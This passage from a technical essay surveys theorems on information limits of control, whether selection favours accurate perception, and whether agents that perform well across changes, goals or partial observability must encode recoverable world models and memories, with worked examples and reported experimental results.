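Sontag, in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, calls the internal model principle a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own technical assumptions. Francis and Wonham's version assumes that the system divides into a controller and the thing it controls, so it does not derive that part of the type signature. Extensions to other systems need further assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) examines a version by Hepburn and Wonham and calls one of its assumptions "rather difficult to motivate".

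### How much information control requires

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure how much a controller must know instead of what form its knowledge takes. They compare *open-loop* control, which ignores the current state, with *closed-loop* control, which responds to it. Their bound for a single step is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(S; C).

Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction in the state's entropy under closed-loop control. C is the controller's setting, which determines its action. I(S; C) is the *mutual information* between the setting and the initial state, the average number of bits of information that one gives about the other. ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that any fixed action can achieve from any initial distribution of states.

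In the proof, we first learn the controller's setting, which lowers our uncertainty about the initial state by I(S; C) bits on average. The controller then applies a fixed action, which can remove at most another ΔH(open) bits. If we then forget the setting, our uncertainty about the final state cannot decrease.

For example, a controller can press a lamp's switch or leave it alone, and the lamp is equally likely to start on or off. Without a sensor, neither action reduces uncertainty about the lamp, so ΔH(open) = 0. A perfect sensor gives the controller one bit of information. By pressing the switch only when the lamp is on, the controller always leaves the lamp off, which removes the whole bit of entropy. A sensor that is right only 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits. Pressing the switch only when this sensor reads "on" leaves the lamp off with probability 0.9. The remaining entropy is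 0.47 bits, so the reduction again equals the information the sensor provides.

A third action, cutting the power, would turn the lamp off whatever its state. ΔH(open) would then be one bit, and the controller could succeed without a sensor. As with the cellar and its powerful cooling unit, the bound correctly implies nothing about how much information the controller has about the lamp's state.

In the theorem, ΔH(open) is the largest entropy reduction that a blind action can achieve from any starting distribution, and descriptions can easily go wrong by considering only the distribution the feedback controller starts from. For example, a dial might have four equally likely positions and two buttons. Button A moves position 2 to 1 and leaves the others alone. Button B moves positions 3 and 4 to 1, position 1 to 3, and position 2 to 4. Pressing either button blindly reduces the entropy from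 2 bits to 1.5. But a controller that knows only whether the dial is in the first two positions or the last two can always bring it to position 1, so one bit of information increases the reduction by 1.5 bits, from 0.5 to 2. The bound still holds because button A removes one bit when positions 1 and 2 are equally likely and the others are impossible, which makes ΔH(open) 1 rather than 0.5.

The bound is also a universal selection result, because any controller that removes more entropy than ΔH(open) must have information about the state at least equal to the excess. A wire from the lamp's sensor to its switch is enough to meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't imply that a controller has a memory or makes predictions. It also limits only the amount of information, not which features of the world that information describes.

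### Does selection favour accurate perception?

The "fitness beats truth" theorem seems to imply that natural selection does not favour animals that see the world as it is, although the results above might seem to support the common idea that it does. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) compares two strategies for choosing between options based on sensory signals. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each signal and chooses the signal whose most probable state has the highest fitness value. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the signal with the highest expected fitness.

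For example, a monkey can search a red bush or a brown one. Red bushes have a 60% chance of containing ripe fruit, worth 5 units of fitness, and otherwise contain nothing. Brown bushes have a 60% chance of containing nuts, worth 4, and a 40% chance of containing grubs, worth 6. The truth strategy compares fruit with nuts and chooses red, which yields an average of 3. The fitness-only strategy chooses brown, which yields an average of 4.8.

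Prakash and colleagues consider all possible fitness functions and all prior probabilities for the states of the world. They prove that if there are *n* possible sensory signals, the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction with probability at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This bound is 50% for five signals and 98% for 101.

The result is weaker evidence against accurate perception than its name suggests. The truth strategy loses in the example because it keeps only the most probable state from the posterior. A monkey that kept accurate probabilities for fruit, nuts and grubs could calculate the expected fitness of each bush and would also choose brown. The theorem therefore shows that ignoring uncertainty can reduce fitness, rather than that representing the world accurately does. It also has the same limitation as the no-free-lunch theorems, because it gives weight to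 every possible fitness function, including those in which similar amounts of food have unrelated values.

A defender of the theorem can fairly reply that a monkey with only one goal doesn't need the probabilities. It could see each bush as a number, 3 or 4.8, and do equally well with less information. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when goals change but perception doesn't. Someone may want a stick as firewood one day and as a weapon another, but the stick looks much the same both times. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving the world accurately disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

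For example, suppose a pool has four possible depths, and an animal can safely drink at depths 2 and 3 and can escape a predator by swimming at depths 3 and 4. If it only needs to drink, it can just distinguish the middle depths from the extremes, and if it only needs to escape, it can just distinguish shallow from deep. If the same perception has to serve both goals, it must distinguish all four depths. The goal corresponds to the later information Y in Wentworth's theorem, and a fixed perceptual system corresponds to the store M.

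The argument depends on perception staying fixed. If the animal could change how it saw the pool whenever its goal changed, two categories would be enough each time. The goals must also divide the depths differently, because a hundred goals that all depend on whether the pool is shallow or deep would still require only two categories. Even an animal that distinguishes all four depths might see them as four unrelated colours, with nothing in its experience to indicate that depth 3 lies between 2 and 4.

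## Recovering a model of the environment from a competent policy

The theorems about regulation and perception concern which situations an agent must tell apart. They do not show that the agent holds anything from which we could predict the effects of its actions, as most people would expect of a world model. Several newer theorems come closer to showing this. They assume an agent that does well under many changes to its environment, or at many goals, and give an observer a procedure for calculating how the environment works from the agent's choices alone.

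### One decision under many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know if it is to keep doing well when its environment changes. They describe the environment with a *causal model*. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. A change is an *intervention*, in which something from outside sets or transforms a variable, as when someone forces a sprinkler on. Their theorem has these main assumptions:

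- The agent makes a single decision, which affects its utility but not the rest of the environment. Predictions and diagnoses are typical examples.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent learns which intervention has occurred and responds with low regret, without further training. It can do so for interventions on every variable and for random mixtures of them.
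- The observer knows the agent's utility function.

For almost all such tasks, an observer who knows the agent's policy under each change can work out the causal model of everything that influences the agent's utility. The recovered model is exact if the agent is optimal and approximate if it has low regret.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent switches from one decision to another. For example, suppose a sprinkler runs on half of all nights. The lawn is wet in the morning with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler ran and 0.2 if it didn't. Without looking outside, the agent must choose boots or shoes. It gets one point for boots on a wet lawn or shoes on a dry one, and nothing otherwise, so boots are better if the probability of a wet lawn exceeds one half.

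Suppose an observer doesn't know that the lawn is wet with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler runs. The observer can tell the agent that someone forced the sprinkler on with probability *p* and otherwise dried the lawn by hand, so the lawn is wet with probability 0.9*p*. As *p* increases, an optimal agent switches from shoes to boots at *p* = 0.556, and the observer calculates 0.5/0.556 = 0.9. If someone instead forces the sprinkler off with probability *p* and otherwise wets the lawn by hand, the agent switches from boots to shoes at *p* = 0.625, which implies that the lawn is wet with probability 0.2 when the sprinkler is off. Mixing ordinary nights with drying by hand shows that the lawn is wet on 55% of ordinary mornings, so the sprinkler must run on half of all nights.

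The observer also learns that the sprinkler wets the lawn and not the other way round, because forcing the sprinkler on or off changes the agent's choice. A record of sprinkler runs and wet mornings could not establish this, because the same frequencies could arise if wet ground triggered a faulty sprinkler.

Suppose the agent is deterministic and may lose up to 0.02 points on average. It can then change its choice anywhere between a 49% and a 51% chance of a wet lawn, so the observer's estimate of the true value, 0.9, lies between 0.88 and 0.92. Richens and Everitt prove that the error generally grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, though the observer may miss weak influences altogether. They also prove a converse, that anyone with an approximate causal model can use it to find low-regret policies for such changes.

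The words "almost all" exclude coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely the utility varies but not its average. Changing that variable never alters the best decision, so nothing about it can be inferred from the agent's choices.

The assumptions are demanding, and one could object that they nearly contain the conclusion, because an agent that responds correctly to every intervention we describe can already answer many causal questions. Richens and Everitt reasonably reply that the observer sees only one kind of decision but can infer from it causal relations between variables that the agent may never observe. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward whose patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To judge their risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. No real doctor copes with every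 possible intervention, though. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would know part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much.

Their theorem also doesn't cover robots and game players, whose actions affect their utility by changing the environment. Richens and Everitt believed this restriction mainly simplified the proofs. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan have since studied this case, called mediation, in *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

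### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They allow actions to change the environment, and they assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one and has at least two actions.
- The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they stay the same over time.
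- It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy, which may use the whole history so far.
- For every goal up to a certain *depth*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order.

These results assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned, and they do not require its preferences to satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

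Suppose a delivery robot gets through a stiff door with probability 0.7 each time it pushes. An observer who doesn't know this number can set the robot a goal with two alternatives:

1. The robot first either beeps or flashes a light.
2. It goes to the door and pushes, then returns and pushes again, until it has made ten attempts.
3. If it beeped, it succeeds by getting through at most *k* times. If it flashed, it succeeds by getting through more than *k* times.

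The robot's first action is therefore a bet on how many times the door will open. If *k* is 6, "more than six" is correct with probability 0.65, so the best robot flashes. If *k* is 7, "at most seven" is correct with probability 0.62, so it beeps. The observer raises *k* from zero and sees the robot switch from flashing to beeping at 7, so the median number of successes is 7. The probability that one push opens the door must then be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704.

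The observer needs to see only the robot's first action, not the push on the door. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives all the transition probabilities. The condition that every state is reachable ensures the robot can always return for another attempt. Without this condition, the best bet could also depend on the risk of getting stuck.

The method works even if the robot makes many mistakes. Suppose the robot achieves only half the best possible success rate on each goal. It can take the worse side of a bet only if that side wins at least half as often as the better one. With 100 attempts at the door, the robot must therefore change its answer somewhere between 68 and 72, so the estimate is within 0.02 of the truth.

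In general, if the true probability is *p* and the goals involve *N* attempts, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N*(1 − δ))). A goal with *N* attempts has a depth of 2*N* + 1, because the first action is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two. For the robot with half the best success rate, the formula gives a cautious bound of 0.065. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An observer can estimate the door's probability to within 0.015 even from an agent with a tenth of the best success rate, if the goals involve 10,000 attempts.

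The estimates are much less useful for rare events. If the robot falls over on one push in a thousand, the best bet on 100 pushes is "at most *k* falls" whatever *k* is, just as it would be if falling were impossible. The observer will therefore estimate the probability as zero. The absolute error is only 0.001, but someone worried about falls can't tell from these bets whether the robot ever falls.

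The agent needs to be good only at the bets, not at every goal, but there are still many bets. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions to estimate. With 100 attempts, each transition has about 100 thresholds, which makes about 200,000 goals. The observer can ask about far fewer by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds in which the agent's choice must change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reports that agents less general than those in the original theorem contain enough information to compute a model.

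### Agents that only look one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to purely *myopic* agents, which care only about the next state. If the robot wants to be in the kitchen after its next move, it has to know which action is most likely to take it there, but not how likely that is. If the observer sees it go left, they can infer only that left is at least as likely to work as right. Left could have a probability of 0.8, or both actions could have a probability of 0.01.

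Richens and colleagues generalise this point in a second theorem. Suppose an agent is optimal for every goal that it must achieve in one step. Its choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and in that environment the probability of reaching a given next state could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent's choices therefore place no limit on any single transition probability, although they do show which actions are at least as good as others.

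A bet about many attempts is different because it compares an event with its opposite. The observer can also vary *k*, and the value at which the agent changes its answer provides a number, not just a ranking.

### Testing the recovery method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from records of 500 to 10,000 random actions, with ten agents for each length.

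In the simplified method, the observer asks whether an agent would rather bet on a run of successes or a run of failures. For example, if a transition has probability 0.8, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 0.11, which is between the chance of one failure (0.2) and the chance of two failures in a row (0.04). From this, the observer estimates the probability at 0.79.

The average errors over all transitions fell as the agents gained experience and the bets became longer:

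| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 100 made almost no difference. The remaining error probably came mostly from the agents, because longer bets measure an agent's opinion more precisely but do not make it more accurate.

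All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case regret was 100% and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average. Their error shrank at about the rate the theorem would predict, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 4%. This is good evidence that the method can work when its assumptions fail.

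The experiment is much weaker evidence that competent agents have to acquire models, because each agent was designed to build an explicit model from its record of experience and use it to work out its bets. The extraction method had no access to this model, but the experiment cannot show what the method would find in an agent trained without an explicit model.

### Average regret and random choices

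Nayebi proves a version of the theorem that needs low regret only on average and allows the agent to choose at random. The goals are the same bets. The observer adds up the robot's probabilities of flashing for every threshold *k* from 0 to *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, then subtracts one half and divides by *n*. The best robot with ten attempts at the door flashes for the seven thresholds from 0 to 6, so the estimate is 6.5/10 = 0.65.

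Low regret restricts the robot's choices only if one side of the bet is reasonably clearly better. If the better side wins with probability 0.75, a regret of 2% means the robot takes the worse side 3% of the time. If the better side wins with probability 0.51, the same regret allows the robot to take the worse side 51% of the time, about as often as if it tossed a coin.

The proof therefore divides the bets into clear and close ones. A bet is clear if the better side wins with probability at least 0.5 + γ, where γ is a number between 0 and 0.5 that we can choose. The theorem then states that the average error over all transitions is at most

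√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √*n* + δ̄ × (1 + 2γ)/(4γ),

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Here δ̄ is the average regret over all transitions and thresholds. The first term allows for arbitrary answers to the close bets, and the second allows for mistakes on the clear ones.

With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 2%, the formula becomes 1.73/√*n* + 0.03. Leaving aside the remainder, the bound is about 0.20 for 100 attempts and about 0.05 for 10,000, and it never falls below 0.03. A different γ would lower the bound for 100 attempts only to about 0.18.

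We can compare these figures with the error of an estimator that ignores the agent and always answers zero. Its average error is one over the number of states, because the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1 for each state and action. The bound of 0.20 is lower than this only if the environment has at most four states, and the bound of 0.05 only if it has at most 21. With 34 or more states, no number of attempts makes the bound lower than this error at this γ and level of regret.

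The problem goes beyond a loose proof. A robot could always bet on "at most *k*" and then wander at random, taking the required action whenever it is in the right state. It would eventually complete all its attempts, because every state is reachable and the goals have no time limit. For a transition with probability *p*, it would bet on the wrong side for roughly a fraction *p* of the thresholds. Its average regret would therefore be at most about one over the number of states, or 1% in an environment with 100 states. Yet the robot would know nothing about the environment, and the observer would estimate every transition probability as zero.

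An average regret of 2% is thus impressive with five states but can be worthless with 100. For the bound to be informative with 1,000 states and γ = 0.25, the average regret must be below 0.07%. The original theorem excludes the wandering robot because it requires good performance on every bet, including those about the stiff door, but no agent in the experiment met that condition either. One could try to define an average that gives more weight to transitions that occur, so that the robot could not score well through thousands of bets on events that never happen.

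### Why the agent need not know what would have happened

Nayebi also asks what kind of causal knowledge these bets reveal. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between predicting from observations, predicting the results of an *intervention*, and answering *counterfactual* questions about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

The recovered transition probabilities describe interventions if choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside. The two effects could differ if something hidden influenced both the action and its outcome. Nayebi allows for a small difference and adds it to the error bound.

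Nayebi uses two simple models to show that the same probabilities do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions. We can picture the models as two machines, each with a button, a lamp and a hidden coin that it tosses every time. In one machine, the lamp lights whenever the coin lands heads, and the button does nothing. In the other, the lamp lights on heads if nobody presses the button and on tails if somebody does. In both machines, the lamp lights half the time, whether or not anyone presses the button.

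Suppose nobody presses the button and the lamp lights, so the coin must have landed heads. If somebody had pressed the button, the lamp would still have lit in the first machine but not in the second. Knowing which machine it has cannot help an agent, because it can never both press and not press on the same toss. We therefore could not tell which machine an agent has even if it performed perfectly at every bet. This problem does not arise in an environment without chance, because the next state then depends only on the current state and the action.

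The transition probabilities also leave out some causal relations that Richens and Everitt's method would recover. Suppose each state of a garden records whether the sprinkler is on and whether the lawn is wet at that moment. The transition probabilities between these states generally don't show whether, within a single time step, the sprinkler affects the lawn or the lawn affects the sprinkler. An agent can pursue any goal in this garden without knowing this, but if someone changes how the sprinkler works, it may need to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

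### How much one goal reveals

Real systems seldom face hundreds of thousands of bets about how often a transition occurs. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider such goals unnatural. Their paper, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, studies an agent with a single goal, which is to maximise its total or average reward over time. The reward depends on the agent's current state. The authors ask how much an observer who knows nothing else about the environment can learn about it from the agent's optimal policy.

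The environment has *n* states and *m* actions. The agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy, which assigns one action to each state. An observer initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that the optimal policy then gives the observer exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward function that does not give every state the same reward.

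In the simplest case, there are two states, one with a higher reward, and two actions. The optimal policy in each state is to take the action more likely to lead to the better state. An observer who sees the policy therefore learns which action is more likely to succeed in each state, but not how likely either action is to succeed. This amounts to 2 × log₂ 2 = 2 bits.

The proof uses symmetry. There are *m*ⁿ possible policies. If one of them is optimal in some environment, we can swap the effects of the actions in each state to get an environment where any other chosen policy is optimal. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, since ties between policies are rare enough to ignore. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to 1/*m*ⁿ of the original range, which is *n* log₂ *m* bits of information.

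With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, so the optimal one provides 20 bits. A complete description of the environment takes 360 numbers, because each of the 40 state-action pairs has ten transition probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves nine free. Even one yes-or-no fact about each of these numbers would take 360 bits. An agent with one goal may therefore be perfect at it while its policy reveals very little about the environment.

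Such a list can carry at most twenty bits, since each of its ten entries is a choice among four actions. The result does not conflict with the theorem about myopic agents, because a policy can contain information about which actions are better without limiting any individual transition probability.

The exact figure depends on the observer's initial ignorance. Harwood and colleagues show that the observer's starting beliefs need not be uniform, provided that relabelling the actions does not change them. This excludes an observer who already knows what the actions tend to do. Someone who knows that the brake pedal usually slows a car learns less from watching a good driver use it. The theorem also requires an optimal policy, whereas the results about bets allow some regret.

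### Does the agent use the model?

An agent can satisfy the theorem about bets without storing or consulting a model, because a lookup table is enough. Suppose a clerk bets on the stiff door by looking up each bet on a printed card. For 100 attempts, the card lists "more than" for every threshold from 0 to 69 and "at most" for every threshold from 70 to 100. We can read off the door's probability from where the entries change, but the clerk only looks up the entry for the given threshold.

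Richens and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model in any particular way, such as for planning. They also make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They claim that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can derive the model from it.

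Richens and colleagues argue convincingly that the recovered model comes from the agent and not from the extraction procedure. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet their conditions, and its only data about the environment are the agent's choices. Any facts it recovers about a particular environment must therefore have been in the policy. They contrast this with the probes that researchers fit to the internal activity of trained networks, where it can be unclear whether the network or the probe contains the model.

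This answer establishes where the information comes from, but not how the agent organises it. An agent that calculates its bets from a stored probability behaves identically to the clerk until something changes. If the door becomes stiffer and its probability falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the agent can correct all its bets by changing one number, while the clerk needs 30 new entries on the card, for the thresholds from 40 to 69.

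A limit on memory would favour the stored probability. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the full set of cards would have about 200,000 entries, compared with 2,000 transition probabilities. But the limit is an additional assumption, like the penalty on storage in Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent uses the probabilities for anything other than these bets.

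The distinction also affects what the theorem implies for engineering. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". *Model-free* methods train an agent without building an explicit model. The conclusion is correct if it means that a sufficiently general policy must contain the information in a model. However, the theorem doesn't show that model-free training cannot produce such a policy, or that engineers would do better to build the model separately. They do argue for explicit models, but their case also rests on practical advantages, such as learning from less data and being easier to inspect.

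They also hope that extracted models will help people check the plans of AI systems that understand an environment better than their supervisors do. For this purpose, an accurate model may be enough, even if the agent doesn't use it. But to understand why an agent acted as it did, a supervisor needs to know what the agent believes. The same procedure can recover these beliefs if we instead assume that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own internal model. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that the agent has one.

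Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many different things, including models that predict the effects of actions, video generators and learned simulators. The clerk's card contains a world model if we only require that someone can derive accurate predictions from the card, but not if we require a component that the agent itself can run to compare possible actions.

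## What performance implies about memory and internal structure

The procedure that recovers transition probabilities from an agent's bets requires an agent that always sees the full state of its environment. Suppose the delivery robot can't tell two stiff doors apart, and on each attempt it reaches one of them at random. One door opens with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7, just as it would if both doors opened with probability 0.7. The robot's best bets are the same in either case, so an observer can't work out from them how likely each door is to open.

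A different problem arises if the robot stays at whichever door it reaches first. In 100 attempts it will get through either about 50 or about 90 times. For every threshold *k* between 62 and 80, "at most *k*" is almost exactly as likely as "more than *k*", so the robot can answer these bets either way with hardly any regret. The observer will estimate a probability between 0.62 and 0.81, although neither door's probability is in that range.

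For partially observable environments, Nayebi therefore asks what the agent can predict about its own future observations instead of trying to recover the hidden states.

### Bets on future observations

An agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far. A *test* is a fixed sequence of actions together with a condition on what the agent observes while carrying them out, such as "take the left corridor and see the charger within a minute". After any history, the condition will hold with some probability *p*. The agent predicts whether the condition will hold, then carries out the actions, and wins if its prediction was right. Its best chance of winning is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

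A test is *confident* after some history if *p* is at least γ away from one half, like the clear bets in Nayebi's fully observed result. With γ = 0.25, an agent that always gives the worse report on such a test has a regret of at least two thirds. If an agent's average regret is 2% and half of its tests are confident, it can give the worse report on at most 6% of the confident ones. This bound is informative only if the tests include some where "yes" is clearly right and some where "no" is. Otherwise an agent could do well by always giving the same answer.

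In this set-up, the test fixes the agent's actions, and the agent's report has no effect on the environment. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, because any agent can privately commit to one of two plans before it acts. Still, the theorem assumes a narrower kind of competence than the fully observed version, where the robot had to find its way back to the door for each attempt. It is also less surprising that an agent good at answering questions about the future must hold information about it. The result about what the agent has to remember is more interesting.

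### What the agent must remember

The cleaning robot from the earlier examples passes a sign at the entrance and can no longer see it at the fork. Suppose the left corridor gets the robot to the charger in time with probability 0.75 if the sign was green and 0.25 if it was red. The test is "go left and arrive in time".

If the robot's memory is in the same state after both signs, the robot must answer "yes" with the same probability, *b*, after each. It then gives the worse answer with probability 1 − *b* after a green sign and *b* after a red sign. These probabilities average one half whatever *b* is, so answering at random doesn't help. The worse answer has a regret of two thirds, so the robot's average regret on this pair of histories is one third.

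Nayebi's memory theorem extends this to a whole evaluation. Each draw in the evaluation consists of a pair of histories that end in the same observation, and a test for them. Suppose that in 10% of draws the agent's memory is the same after both histories, although the test requires opposite confident answers. With γ = 1/4, the agent's average regret is then at least 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.033, however well it does in the other 90%. In general, if the share of such draws is *s*, the average regret is at least *s* × 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

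The theorem also lets us infer something about an agent's internal state from its regret. An agent with an average regret of 1% can confuse histories in this way in at most 3% of draws. But it can still forget, with little added regret, anything that the evaluation seldom tests. If the sign matters in one draw in a thousand, a robot that ignores it may lose only 0.0003 on average.

### From yes-or-no answers to probabilities

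Knowing that an agent distinguishes two histories doesn't tell us what probabilities it assigns after each of them. Suppose a sealed box contains a black or a white ball. The box opens at the next step, and from then on the agent always sees the ball. In one world the ball is black with probability 0.6, and in another with probability 0.9. The condition in any yes-or-no bet is met by black, white, both or neither. Black is more likely in both worlds, so the best answer to every bet is the same in both. Nayebi uses an environment of this form to prove that even perfect answers to such bets need not reveal the probabilities, only whether each is above or below one half.

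The remedy is to have the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to vary that chance. We can offer it ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the ball is black with probability 0.72, the best agent bets on black when the lottery's chance is 65% or lower, which is seven of the ten cases, and enters the lottery in the other three. The observer therefore estimates the probability of black as 7/10.

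Nayebi proves that with *K* evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error of these estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4*K*²). For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, each estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. With a single lottery at 50%, the bound on the error is 0.5, which is no better than knowing which side of 50% the true value is on.

Small amounts of regret weaken the result considerably. If the average regret is 2%, the bound allows a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 0.21, even with ten lotteries. An observer who ignored the agent and always guessed one half would have a typical error of 0.29 if all probabilities were equally common. A better proof would not help much, because an agent with about this much regret can produce an error this large. An agent that treats an 80% chance as a certainty will turn down all ten lotteries, but only the 85%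 and 95% lotteries would have been better. Its average regret is about 2.2%, and the observer's estimate is wrong by 0.2.

This method recovers a separate prediction for each history and test, not a compact model that generates them. Nayebi shows that an observer can also recover the rule for updating the predictions after each new action and observation. This requires that the probabilities of a finite set of core tests linearly determine those of all other tests, and that the regret is small enough.

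Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* proves that any agent that is optimal for a sufficiently rich class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of its observations. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment with a hidden state. An observer can retest an agent that sees everything by waiting until it returns to the same state, but when the state is hidden, nobody can be sure that it has returned. They therefore assume that the environment can restart, so that the same history can occur again and the observer can probe the agent repeatedly from the same point.

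An exact history can take a very long time to recur. A particular sequence of ten coin tosses, for example, recurs once in 1,024 restarts on average. But if only the number of heads matters for what comes next, any sequence with the same number will do, and one with five heads turns up about once in four restarts. Goyal and Yadav show that it is enough to reach approximately the same *belief state*, meaning the probabilities of the hidden states given the history. This adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. Their result requires optimal agents, whereas Nayebi's allows some regret.

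### Modularity, regimes and convergence

Nayebi derives three further results, each requiring an extra assumption about the tests or the agent. The names of these results suggest more than the proofs establish.

**Modularity.** Suppose the tests fall into separate blocks, with 80% about the weather and 20% about traffic. If an agent's average regret is 1% and γ is 0.25, it can confuse histories that call for opposite confident answers in at most 3.75% of the weather draws and 15% of the traffic draws. Its memory must therefore hold information relevant to every block, though the guarantee is weaker for blocks that come up less often. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but the agent need not have separate components for weather and traffic. It could record "wet and busy", "wet and quiet", "dry and busy" and "dry and quiet" as four arbitrary symbols, in which case no part of its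 memory would be about the weather alone.

**Regime tracking.** Suppose that the environment can be in different regimes, and that two histories call for opposite confident answers to the same test only if their regimes differ. For example, when the doorbell rings, somebody will probably open the door within a minute if the owner is home, but probably not if the owner is away. A household robot that saw the owner leave in the morning must remember this in some form to have low regret on questions about the doorbell.

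Nayebi compares such memories to functional primitives of emotion, because moods and bodily drives also persist and affect many kinds of behaviour. The theorem requires only that the agent's memory differ between regimes when the difference reverses a confident answer. A summer/winter switch on a heating system could satisfy it. A variable that influences attention, learning and behaviour across many tasks would also satisfy it, but the proof does not show that agents must have one. Nayebi describes the comparison as a claim about functional organisation and makes no claims about subjective experience.

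**Convergence.** If two agents face the same tests and their regret approaches zero, their memories must eventually agree up to a relabelling, provided that two more conditions hold:

- Neither agent's memory makes any distinction beyond those that confident answers require.
- Whenever the confident answers differ between two histories, at least one test calls for opposite confident answers.

One caretaker might use red, green and blue cards and another the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and we could translate perfectly between them. This depends on the ban on extra distinctions. Without it, one caretaker could also record the day of the week, and nobody could recover that from the other's cards. The other condition is restrictive too. If "yes" is right 75% of the time after one history and 50% after another, no test of this kind separates them, and the theorem does not apply to a set of histories that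 includes such a pair. The theorem also does not establish how similar two codes look, which is what researchers usually measure when they compare trained networks.

### Agents that must discover where they are

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) proves a similar theorem for agents that choose their own actions. The agent knows its goal and sees its current state, but it doesn't know which of several *domains* it is in, and its actions may have different effects in each. The theorem applies when every good policy passes through the same state in two domains but must act differently there.

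Suppose this state is a fork where a wrong turn lowers the agent's expected total reward by 0.5, and later rewards count as much as early ones. If an agent always reaches the fork and its expected total is within 0.05 of the best possible in each domain, it takes the wrong turn at most 10% of the time. It therefore turns left at least 90% of the time in the domain where left is correct, and at most 10% of the time in the other. Since the agent sees the same fork and has the same goal in both domains, this difference in behaviour must come from its memory. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference in memory by *total variation distance*, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Here the distance between the memory distributions in the two domains must be at least 0.8.

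Another theorem shows that there is a decoder that takes an agent's memory and an action and returns approximate probabilities for the next state. The theorem assumes that the memory is enough to estimate the value of each action for a set of probe goals, where these values equal expected features of the next state. This is a much weaker link between performance and knowledge, because the theorem does not derive that assumption from the agent's success at its ordinary goals.

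Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a small maze whose corridor forks into an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which end it should reach, but one of the two domains swaps the "up" and "down" controls. They trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each time. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the domain from the agent's internal activity at the fork, and small networks to predict the next state from that activity and the action.

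| Agent | Success rate | Domain identified on later visits to the fork | Error in predicting the next state at the fork | Error when always guessing the commonest next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Sees a window of three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, sees states | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
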